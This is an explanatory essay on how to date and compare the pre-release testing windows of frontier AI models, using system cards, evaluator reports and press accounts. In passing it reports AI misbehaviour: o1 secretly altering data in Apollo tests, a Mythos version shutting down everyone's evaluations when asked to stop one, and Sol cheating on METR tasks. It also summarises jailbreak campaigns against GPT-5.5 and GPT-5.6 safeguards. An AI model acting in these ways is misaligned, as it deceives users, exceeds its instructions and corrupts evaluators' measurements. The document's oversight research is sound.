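# Reconstructing how long frontier AI models were tested before release

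## What is a testing window, and what public evidence is there of one?

A testing window is the period when people test a new AI model before the public can use it. Its length matters mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because developers and governments worry that one might help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic look for these dangers before launch and publish some of their findings in a system card, a document that describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A card can contain dozens of charts of test results, but developers rarely include the date testing started or the number of days it took.

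No common rule makes developers publish their testing dates, so outsiders reconstruct the window from whatever dates they can find. They care about its length because a short window may mean shallow tests or a developer in a hurry. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers who get one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, since they have no time to design new tests or re-run the ones that failed. This is a judgement based on reading evaluators' reports, not a measured effect.

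### From training run to release

While a model trains, the developer saves copies of it at intervals, called checkpoints. Testers can question a checkpoint much as they would the finished product, but an early one may teach them little. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives the example of a benchmark run before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Developers still track quick measures during training, such as scores on standard question sets, and a sudden jump is a reason to test more thoroughly.

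The heavier testing starts once the developer has a version it might release. The Frontier Model Forum says that comparing the new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing for particular skills whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Full simulations, in which novices attempt a sequence of stand-in tasks with and without the model's help, cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release. At most developers, the team that runs these tests is separate from the team that builds the model.

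Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models with one called Sol at the top, names five of them:

- SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk
- Irregular, a security lab that tests hacking ability
- METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a software task a model can finish alone
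- Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming
- the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)

SecureBio worked on two pre-release checkpoints and on a "railfree" variant, presumably one with its refusals stripped out.

Testers inside and outside the company also have to do elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote before it took that name in February 2025, lists the usual methods. Testers reword prompts, train the model further on the task, get around its safeguards, or wrap it in software that lets it use tools and try again. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed days later, once somebody has built it better tools, which is one reason the length of the testing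 window matters.

Safeguard tests, by contrast, check whether the measures around a capable model work. Those measures include training the model to refuse, filters that read a conversation and block answers, and limits on who gets access. Red-teamers, whom the developer invites to attack the system, look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations as well as UK AISI, and repaired the safeguards as reports came in, so the system changed during testing. In every round, often within hours, UK AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many hacking requests.

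Testing ends with a decision about whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company makes the decision. Users then receive the final configuration, the exact combination of model, settings and safeguards at launch. One model can have more than one final configuration. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single model as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners.

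A model can have more than one release date. In a staged release, selected users get the model first and the public gets it later, if at all. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners, at the US government's request, and kept testing it during the preview. R&D World, a trade publication, dates that preview to 26 June 2026. The system card for the general release is dated 9 July.

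Until recently, outside evaluators often started work shortly before launch, with the final checkpoint, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes. That has started to change. In September, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's new policy in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. At that time, OpenAI had not named a partner or set terms of access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. A team that works inside a company for months may see several models at various stages, and its testing window for any one of them has no obvious start date.

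### Four meanings of "testing time"

Suppose a developer builds a model called Heron. The developer's staff start testing an early checkpoint on Monday 2 March 2026 and finish their last safeguard test on Friday 8 May. An outside evaluator gets access to a later checkpoint on Monday 13 April, spends a week connecting its software and fixing errors, then runs tests from Monday 20 April to Thursday 30 April. Three people each spend eight hours per working day on those tests. Heron goes on sale on Tuesday 12 May.

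| Meaning | What it covers | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own testing | First internal test to last internal test | 67 days |
| Access window | Evaluator's first access to a pre-release version until release | 29 days |
| Active testing period | The time during which the evaluator was running tests | 10 days |
| Staff hours | Three people, nine working days, eight hours a day | 216 hours |

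If the developer announced that it had tested Heron for more than two months, and a critic complained that outsiders had tested it for ten days, both would be right.

The length of a window also depends on whether it is measured in calendar days or business days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses business days, which exclude weekends and public holidays. Heron's 29-day access window contains 21 business days, or 20 in a country where 1 May is a public holiday.

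Disclosures usually give only one of the four. METR reported that it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, which is an access window. The time spent running tests can be much shorter. The AI Security Institute says its lightest tier of automated tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking the results and writing them up. Its middle tier, which adds manual work on elicitation, takes one to two weeks for the tests alone, and its most thorough tier takes several weeks. To avoid wasting access, the institute designs its experiments and drafts its reports before it receives the model. An evaluator that prepares this way gets more testing done in the same window than one that starts from nothing.

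Staff hours are the hardest of the four to convert into dates. Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator's staffing stays constant, so that longer access means more expert hours. This is reasonable for comparing arrangements in general, but it doesn't work for interpreting a particular claim. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported more than 1,000 hours of external red-teaming. At forty hours a week, 1,000 hours could be one person working for 25 weeks or 25 people working for one week. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more useful because it gives both team size and duration, six people inside OpenAI for four months, although it describes a plan for work across development and not the testing of one release.

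Machine time alone is also not enough to work out how long testing lasted, because that depends on how many chips ran at once. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours, measured by the output of one older chip, on an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take about a month on a thousand such chips or three days on ten thousand.

### Where the dates come from

Even a long system card may give few testing dates. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI dates only one outside test. Four red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month, which is consistent with the general release 36 days later, on 9 July. The preview for trusted partners began only 23 days after the testers got access, so some of this testing must have happened while those partners already had the model. The card also includes results for SecureBio, Irregular, METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI,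 but doesn't say when they tested the model.

Many cards also have a change log, which lists corrections made since publication. It dates only the edits to the document. One entry for the Claude Fable 5 card corrects the description of a benchmark, because Anthropic had described a grading change that was not yet part of the runs behind the published scores. The correction clarifies what the testers did, but not when they did it. Dated notes inside a card need similar care. The GPT-5.6 card, published on 9 July, contains an update marked 27 June, which suggests that this part of the text dates from the preview. The card also contains results on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) that OpenAI added on 3 August, but a reader cannot tell from the note whether those tests took place before or after launch.

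Evaluators' own reports are better evidence when they mention access, as METR's did for GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided, including the final checkpoint and the railfree version, but not the day access began or how long it lasted. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review. An outsider can't know whether the agreement has anything to do with the missing dates.

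A report without testing dates still has a publication date. METR published on 26 June, so the tests in the report had ended by then. This date is a bound, meaning the earliest or latest date, or the shortest or longest duration, that the evidence allows. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a running list, gives publication dates back to March 2023 and shows whether each developer took part. Developer participation matters because METR sometimes evaluates a model only after release and without the developer, as an ordinary customer might, and those evaluations have no pre-release window to reconstruct.

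Posts from government institutes provide much the same evidence as evaluators' reports. The publication date gives the latest date the tests could have ended, and the start date appears only if the institute includes it. General posts on method, such as *Early lessons*, give typical durations. These can show that a proposed window is implausibly short for the tests claimed, but they cannot show when a particular model was tested.

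A dated version name is a model name that includes a date and refers to one fixed version. If Heron's developer sold it as "heron-2026-04-24", and the date marked the day the developer froze that version, the evaluator who started tests on 20 April must have started on an earlier version. But the date might mark the launch or some other step, and a reader has to find out which. Plain product names are less informative, because one name can cover more than one version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, the company put a new version of Sol into ChatGPT but kept the old one in its coding tool, Codex. Both versions had the same name, and the card distinguishes them by month of release.

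Launch announcements give the end of the testing window. Their dates are usually the firmest available, since customers and reporters can see a release for themselves. In a staged release, the reader still has to check who got the model on that date. Announcements seldom help establish when testing started.

The remaining evidence is press reports that rely on unnamed staff, the best known being the Financial Times report of April 2025 on testing at OpenAI. People inside a company may know the day testing began, which its documents omit, and they can talk about launches for which no evaluator published anything. But readers cannot check these accounts against a record. A source who remembers "a few days" of testing may mean the access window, the active testing period or one team's share of the work. Unless the reporter asked which, the figure could belong in any of several rows of Heron's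 table.

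## How are the start and the end of testing dated?

The start of a testing window is usually harder to date than the end, because nobody outside the company sees an evaluator log in for the first time. What developers and evaluators disclose about the start is usually one of four things. From most to least reliable, they are:

1. the day an evaluator got access
2. the time between access and launch, as in "four weeks before release"
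3. the date when the developer began recruiting testers
4. the date when the developer's own staff began using the model

The ranking depends on how much can happen between the dated event and the first test. An evaluator that already has access may need a few days to connect its software. A newly recruited tester may have to wait for a contract, an account or a model that is ready to test. Staff may start using a model in their daily work before or after a given test begins.

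### Stated access dates

The clearest example is the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI launched on 12 September 2024. It gives the day METR received each version and the day METR stopped testing, 9 September (OpenAI, 2024).

| Version | METR got access | Days until last test (9 September) | Days until launch (12 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early o1-preview | 26 August | 14 | 17 |
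| o1-mini | 28 August | 12 | 15 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 6 | 9 |

A stated access date gives the exact start of the access window, but only the earliest possible start of active testing. METR can't have tested o1-preview before 3 September, but it may have run its first test a day or two later. The usual mistake is to count all six days as testing. The error is probably small here, because METR had already worked with an early version for over a week and would not have had to connect its software from scratch. An evaluator that gets its only version six days before the deadline could spend much of that time on setup.

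When a developer sends several versions, the analyst also has to choose between access dates. METR had some version of o1 for 14 days before it stopped testing, but had o1-preview for only six. Secondary sources can easily omit one of these dates. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected testing times for thirteen launches. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. miclchen advises readers to check the original documents. The o1 entry gives 28 August and 3 September, from a sentence in METR's report, but omits 26 August, which is in the system card. Anyone relying on that entry would date the start of METR's work on o1 two days too late.

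GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has an equally precise record for one evaluator. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. SecureBio gave the same dates in its own report, but as the period when it had access. Both descriptions can be true if SecureBio worked throughout that period. The two documents share some wording almost exactly, so one probably draws on the other. Their agreement makes a typing error unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two records kept separately.

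SecureBio's dates also show that an access window can overstate how long an evaluator was able to test. OpenAI dated the card 23 April, so SecureBio's access window was 21 days, but SecureBio could use the checkpoints only during the first week. When a document gives the day access ended, an analyst should report that day too, because otherwise readers will assume that the evaluator could test until launch.

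Even when the dates are exact, the length of a testing period depends on whether both the first and last day are counted. miclchen counts both 2 April and 9 April to give SecureBio eight days, but subtracts one date from the other to give METR six days with o1-preview. The two periods are eight and seven days if both end dates are counted, or seven and six if one date is subtracted from the other. Mixing the methods doubles the difference between the two evaluators from one day to two, though one day would hardly matter in a window of two months.

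### Dates relative to launch

Evaluators often disclose only how long before launch they got access, and few of these relative dates come with a timeline to check them against. METR's "four weeks" for GPT-5 can be checked because miclchen also quotes METR's timeline, in which the first checkpoint arrived on 10 July 2025 and the release followed on 7 August, exactly four weeks later.

When a source gives the length of testing but no exact dates, the first problem is rounding. If the writer rounded to the nearest week, "four weeks" could mean 25 to 31 days, and "a week" could mean four to ten. The error is up to three days either way in both cases, but that is nearly half of the shorter period. This matters because the short testing periods are the ones people argue about.

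The other problem is that a relative date depends on which launch the writer had in mind. One person could write that OpenAI's red-teamers got GPT-5.6 "about three weeks before launch", counting to the partners' preview, and another could write "about five weeks", counting to the general release. An evaluator that drafts its report before launch may also count back from a planned date that the developer later changes.

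A duration alone is less useful than a relative date. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, according to a passage that miclchen quotes from OpenAI's card, but those could be any seven days before the launch. To date that period, an analyst also needs its first or last day.

### Recruitment dates

The public record of outside testing for GPT-4 starts with recruitment. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card* that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe the model and test it adversarially. It launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, depending on the day in August that recruitment began.

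That is the longest these experts could have been testing GPT-4. Recruiting began in August, but an expert who joined in November could not have started before then, and there may have been a gap between joining and getting access. The experts also worked in several rounds, first on early versions and later on versions with some of the safeguards in place. People often mistakenly write that outsiders tested GPT-4 for seven months.

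Press interviews give a better idea of the amount of work. The Financial Times (2023) reported in April that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months. OpenAI said there were more than 50 experts. If there were exactly 50, they would have spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total, with each working at most about one full-time week.

Much of the apparent thirtyfold cut in testing time, from seven months for GPT-4 to one week for SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5, could come from the choice of start date. The GPT-4 figure starts at recruitment and the SecureBio figure at access. The gap in hours per expert is much smaller. SecureBio reported that three of its experts spent a combined 22 hours or so on manual testing, about seven hours each, alongside its automated tests. The GPT-4 experts each spent, on average, somewhere between 1.5 and 5.5 times as long. This comparison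 is also imperfect, because it sets a whole panel of experts against one of several organisations that tested GPT-5.5.

The same card gives more detail about OpenAI's own testing. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI wrote that it had been evaluating, adversarially testing and improving the model since then. "Finished training" presumably refers to the main training run on internet text, because OpenAI kept fine-tuning the model until it had the launch version. The end of training is a fairly good start date for a developer's own tests but a poor one for tests by outsiders, who may get access months later.

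OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. Six months before the launch was mid-September, not August. The period included safety training as well as testing, and the figure may be rounded, so it can't be used to date the start of either kind of testing.

### First internal use

Sometimes the only date before launch is the day staff started using the model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that an early version became available for internal use on 24 February. The card is dated 7 April, 42 days later.

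Before that, Anthropic had carried out a 24-hour review, the first time it had held a model back from widespread internal use for such a check. Only a small group could use the model during the review. Teams from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's internal coding tools, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders read the combined findings before letting staff use the model as an agent. If internal use followed immediately, the review began around 23 February.

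The date of internal use shows that a working version existed and that Anthropic had already done some testing. Anthropic had been running tests throughout post-training, the stage after the main training run, and during the 24-hour review, so treating 24 February as the start of all testing would make the window too short. But treating the whole 42 days as testing would overstate the amount of testing, since much of what staff did with the model in those weeks was ordinary work.

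Testing is hard to separate from internal use, because ordinary work turned up problems that the tests had missed. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it took down similar evaluations for everyone at the company. Anthropic wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. Such incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated audits had trouble imitating. The two periods should have separate entries, because leaving out internal use omits some of the most informative weeks, while counting all of it as testing gives a figure longer than any evaluator's access window.

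Internal use is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence for dating outside evaluators' tests. METR and the research group Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release, but either could have started before Anthropic's staff began using the model, or weeks after.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed a similar sequence, but its internal stage is undated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted use, then wider availability to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI also based the monitoring system it launched with Astra on the one it used internally. That implies enough internal use before 3 September for OpenAI to learn something from it, but an analyst can't work out how many days the internal use lasted.

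### Last tests and preliminary results

The end of testing also has four possible dates: the last test, the day the evaluator hands over preliminary results, the model's release, and the publication of the evaluator's report. The last test is the right end date for an active testing period, and the release is the right one for an access window. If nobody has disclosed the date of the last test, the date of the preliminary results can replace it, with the report's publication date as a last resort.

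The choice of end date can change the answer a good deal. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before launch, which is a third of its nine-day access window. SecureBio stopped 14 days before the GPT-5.5 card came out, which is two thirds of its 21-day window. The evaluator can use the time after the last test to write up its findings, and the developer can use it to act on them, but that time isn't testing.

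If a source gives a start date and a duration, we can calculate the last day of testing. For example, the UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days starting on 13 November 2025, so the last day was 20 or 21 November, depending on whether the first day counts.

Testing of a model may continue after one evaluator finishes. According to the o1 card, METR finished on 9 September, but OpenAI wrote that other red-teamers had access to various versions from early August through mid-September. The model launched on 12 September, so "mid-September" could mean just before the release or some days after it. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported an internal adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before that version went on sale. It had already tested several similar versions, so this was a late test, and its date does not show when testing began.

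Some testing continues after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that red-teaming lasted until late June 2024, although the model came out in May. Developers also correct results later. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original tests wrongly. The corrected scores presumably come from runs after the model's release on 3 September. An analyst measuring the length of pre-release testing therefore has to stop counting at the release date.

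Preliminary results don't always mark the end of an evaluator's work. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 4 November 2025 and shared preliminary findings ten days later, on 14 November, according to miclchen. But METR described the evaluation as taking two weeks, which would put its end on 18 November, the day before METR published its report. So METR probably kept working after it shared its first findings, though perhaps on analysis rather than new tests. For GPT-5, by contrast, the 22 days from first checkpoint to preliminary results fit METR's description of a three-week evaluation.

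A developer can't take an outside result into account before receiving it. The handover date therefore matters more than the date of the last test when working out how much outside evidence the company had when it decided to release.

### Release and publication

The release date is the latest that pre-release testing could have ended, even when no other dates are known. Testers may have finished earlier, as METR did with o1-preview and SecureBio did with GPT-5.5.

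The publication date of an evaluator's report can be a much worse guide to when testing ended. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's list of evaluations gives 4 April as the date of its report on the model, at least 35 days later. But METR wrote in the report, as miclchen quotes it, that most of the work took "a single week". An analyst who took 4 April as the end of testing would count more than five weeks instead of about one, and most of those weeks would fall after the launch.

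The publication date is a useful bound when the report comes out on or before launch day, because it places the tests before the release. When the report comes out weeks later, the date doesn't establish whether the tests took place before or after the launch. miclchen counts METR's week with Claude 3.7 as pre-release work, but that needs evidence other than the report's date.

Evaluators vary in how long they take to publish, so an analyst can't subtract a standard delay from a report's date to estimate when testing ended. Even within 2024, the gap between a model's release and METR's report on it varied widely. METR published its o1-preview report on the day of the launch, but its GPT-4o report is dated 7 August 2024, 86 days after the model came out. Its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, is dated 30 October 2024.

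Reports can also change after publication. The day after it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The new version shows that Eleos had revised its text, but not that it ran new tests.

### Staged releases

When a developer releases a model in stages, an analyst who ends the testing window at "the release" still has to choose which stage to use. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra show that this choice can matter a lot or very little.

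| Model | Event chosen as the end | Date in 2026 | Resulting window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Staff get wide access | 24 February | 24 hours, counting only the internal review |
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners get access | 7 April | 42 days from first internal use |
| Mythos Preview | General release | None | No end date |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations get access | 3 September | Shortest window |
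| GPT-6 Astra | Business and Pro customers get access | 4 September | 1 day longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Plus customers get access | 4 or 5 September | 1 or 2 days longer |

If every testing window ends at general release, Mythos Preview's window has no end date, because Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. The same rule adds a day or two to Astra's window and 13 days to GPT-5.6's, the time between its preview and general release.

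When a developer releases a model to partners before the public, either release can reasonably be treated as the end of testing. One reason to use the earlier date is that partners can misuse the model or lose control of it as soon as they have it, so any later testing is of a model already in use. But the partners are few and chosen by the developer, which can still repair the safeguards before the general release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The general release is therefore the relevant date if the main concern is what the public might do with the model. For comparing many models, the first release that the developer announces is the better default, mainly because every released model has one. The general release date can be listed beside it.

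The word "announces" matters because outsiders often use a model before its developer would call it released. Anthropic shared earlier versions of Mythos Preview with some outside pilot users, and OpenAI collected feedback on real uses of GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing it. These users were partly customers and partly testers. If their first day of access counted as the release, the testing period for GPT-5.5 might end before SecureBio had begun its work. An analyst can avoid this by treating such programmes as part of the testing record and noting that they existed.

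A staged release also means more dates to check, and the later stages tend to have worse sources. Astra's first stage is well documented. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September and wrote in it that it was releasing the model that day. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of the rollout on the same date. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to a limited set of organisations at once and to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". It gave no exact dates for the later stages, so those have to come from press reports.

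*OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) is dated 4 September, but its body evidently describes 3 September, the day of the launch, and only an update describes the 4th. The body refers to OpenAI's announcement "today", while the update, a note at the top, begins "A day later" and reports that Business and Pro customers were now getting the model. Reading "today" as 4 September would put the launch a day late.

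Time zones make it hard to date Astra's release to Plus customers. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*, reported from Turkey on the morning of 5 September that OpenAI was opening Astra to them, when it was still the evening of 4 September in California, where OpenAI is based. A one-day error matters little in a window of several weeks, but it could be larger than the gap between two of Astra's stages.

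The first stage included only enterprise customers on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. This was a narrower group than "a limited set of organizations" might suggest, and OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the paying users who had to wait. OpenAI also planned to give security teams a version of Astra with looser safeguards in the weeks after launch. For tests of those looser safeguards, 3 September is too early an end date, because no customer had that version yet.

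## Was the version tested the version released?

Exact dates show how long an evaluator had a model, but not whether it was the model that users later got. If Heron's developer had kept training it after the outside evaluator finished, the evaluator's ten days of testing would have been on an earlier model, and nobody outside the company would have tested the released one. In the list of testing times, miclchen warns that the checkpoints evaluators receive could differ meaningfully from the public models. The Financial Times report of April 2025 also included an allegation that OpenAI had tested earlier versions than it released. An analyst should therefore record the version tested alongside the start and end dates.

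### What can change before launch

Further training changes the model itself. A developer can also change the system prompt, tools, safeguards or amount of computation used per answer without changing the model, and any of these can alter a test result.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In Apollo Research's tests of o1, which OpenAI summarised, a few words in the system prompt made a large difference. When Apollo instructed o1 to pursue a goal at all costs, and that goal conflicted with the user's, o1 secretly altered data in 19% of cases. When Apollo gave it the goal without the insistence, it did so in 6%. Apollo wrote those instructions for its experiment, but a developer that edits its own system prompt shortly before launch could also change how the model behaves.

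METR's tests of o1 show that a model's performance can depend on its tools. With simple software for running the model as an agent, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on sale. After METR adapted the software slightly, o1 did about as well as humans who had two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 used its tools wrongly. METR also didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. A finished product with the right tools could do better than the version METR tested.

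Safeguards can change a test result completely. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking tasks, using the best jailbreak from its automated search. With blocking turned off, the jailbreak succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks. It succeeded on 10.0% in an early test with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

Computing effort is how much work a model does before it answers, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its narrower hacking tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at those limits. A customer who paid for more tokens could therefore get better results than UK AISI did. Developers also add new settings at launch. According to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the GPT-5.6 launch added a "max" level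 of reasoning effort and an "ultra" mode, in which the model hands parts of a job to other agents.

Ideally an analyst would compare all five, but most disclosures identify only the checkpoint, and some don't even do that.

### From the final checkpoint to an earlier one

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest match on record between the version tested and the version released. METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, though Sol cheated too often on the tasks for METR to trust its main measurement. The railfree version was deliberately further from what users received. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows why evaluators want such versions. The model refused so many requests in one set of biology tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. A version without refusals better shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, while the released version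 better shows what an ordinary user will see.

OpenAI kept repairing the safeguards after METR published its report, so even the final checkpoint is not the final configuration. This probably matters little for METR's results, which concern the model's abilities. But METR's June report can't cover the new version of Sol that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August.

For GPT-5.5, the evaluators' versions are harder to match to the release. OpenAI described them in several ways:

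| Evaluator | Subject of the tests | OpenAI's description of the version |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Biology and hacking | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals |
| UK AISI | Hacking | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A "representative checkpoint of the final model" |
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints that "differ slightly" from the deployed model |
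| Irregular | Hacking | "GPT-5.5", with no checkpoint specified |

OpenAI didn't define "representative". The word could mean the released model itself, or one that OpenAI considered similar enough. When describing part of CAISI's work, OpenAI also used the phrase "launch versions", which supports the first meaning but doesn't confirm it. An analyst should quote OpenAI's wording rather than change it to "the final model". SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model and report any differences "as needed". If no such report appears, a reader can't tell whether SecureBio found no differences or never repeated the tests.

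The o1 model, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, is the best-documented case of a partial match. OpenAI named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. It tested the December release for disallowed content, jailbreaks and performance in other languages. Outside red-teamers attacked the near-final checkpoint, which users didn't get, and OpenAI tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. People who ask how long a frontier model was tested usually mean red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities.

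OpenAI added this explanation on 19 December, two weeks after the launch. Until then, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) included only a general warning that the production model's scores might vary slightly. The delay misled at least one close reader, the blogger thezvi. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained of losing several hours and having to rewrite a finished draft after discovering that the card was mostly not about the released model. thezvi also presumed that METR had tested the final o1, but according to the card, METR had "an earlier checkpoint".

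The explanation doesn't establish how long outside red-teamers tested the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI listed that checkpoint as the version for outside red-teaming, but elsewhere in the card it wrote that red-teamers had various snapshots from October to early December. Both can be true if most of the reported results came from the near-final version. But only part of those roughly two months can count as testing of that version, and OpenAI didn't say when red-teamers received it.

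OpenAI relied less on older results for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. In the *o3-mini System Card*, only the red-teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI ran the other evaluations on the final model.

Of these cases, GPT-4.5 has the loosest match between the version tested and the version released. METR had an earlier checkpoint, unnamed and undated, for seven days (OpenAI, 2025). It ran what OpenAI called quick experiments, using agent software that METR had tuned for o1. METR's findings placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, which seemed consistent with the internal results OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training, on early versions after the main training run, and on the launched model. Those tests could connect METR's checkpoint to the release, but a reader would need OpenAI's scores for both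 versions.

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat on a final version because nobody has to recruit people for them. Red-teaming and studies with human participants take longer, so their results are more likely to come from an older checkpoint, as they did with o3-mini. If that is the general pattern, a late change to a model most weakens the evidence that took the longest to gather.

### GPT-5.5's safeguards

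Before GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, UK AISI used the checkpoints in the table above to measure how well the model could hack. It separately tested whether the safeguards would stop somebody from using that ability.

UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. According to OpenAI, it worked on every malicious hacking request the company had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

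OpenAI also ran campaigns with outside red-teamers, and it reported that later configurations held up better against attacks that had worked before. It said the launch configuration blocked every high-severity hacking jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified, but it didn't say whether the configuration also blocked the jailbreaks UK AISI had found. Blocking known attacks shows that the repairs worked, but not how long an expert would need to find a new attack.

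Testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, suggests that the answer could be hours. UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks as OpenAI repaired the model's safeguards, and it expected further testing to find more. GPT-5.6 had different safeguards from GPT-5.5, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5's final configuration was weak, but it is a good reason not to treat repaired safeguards as if they had passed a test.

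Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. That criticism is fair because, although outsiders took part in the other campaigns, the published account of the results is OpenAI's. Transformer also accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts gave OpenAI further protection.

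The case shows that the testing windows for a model and its safeguards need to be dated separately. UK AISI's hacking tests measure what the model can do, so they remain informative if OpenAI later changes a filter, but its safeguard tests do not, because each repair creates a new configuration that nobody has tested yet. UK AISI's window for testing GPT-5.5's final safeguards was effectively zero, however long it spent on the earlier ones. The six hours can't be used as the window, since they measure the effort behind one jailbreak, not the length of the whole test.

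The same distinction applies to the 36 days that private red-teamers had with GPT-5.6 before its general release. They worked through a connection that OpenAI built to behave like the product, but the company kept changing the safeguards behind it. The 36 days therefore cover a series of configurations. The red-teamers could test the last one only after the final repair, and OpenAI didn't give the date of that repair.

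### Dates in version names

When developers don't disclose how long they tested a model, subtracting the date in its version name from its launch date doesn't reliably fill the gap, as three examples show. The o1 label comes from OpenAI's system card, and the other two are the names Anthropic uses when it serves its models to software developers. The dates for Anthropic's launches and UK AISI's tests come from miclchen.

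| Version name | Launch | Gap between name and launch | Outside testing before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-dec5-release | 5 December 2024 | 0 days | Red-teamers had various snapshots from October |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 29 September 2025 | 0 days | UK AISI got an early snapshot 7 days before launch |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 24 November 2025 | 23 days | UK AISI tested for 8 days, starting on 13 November |

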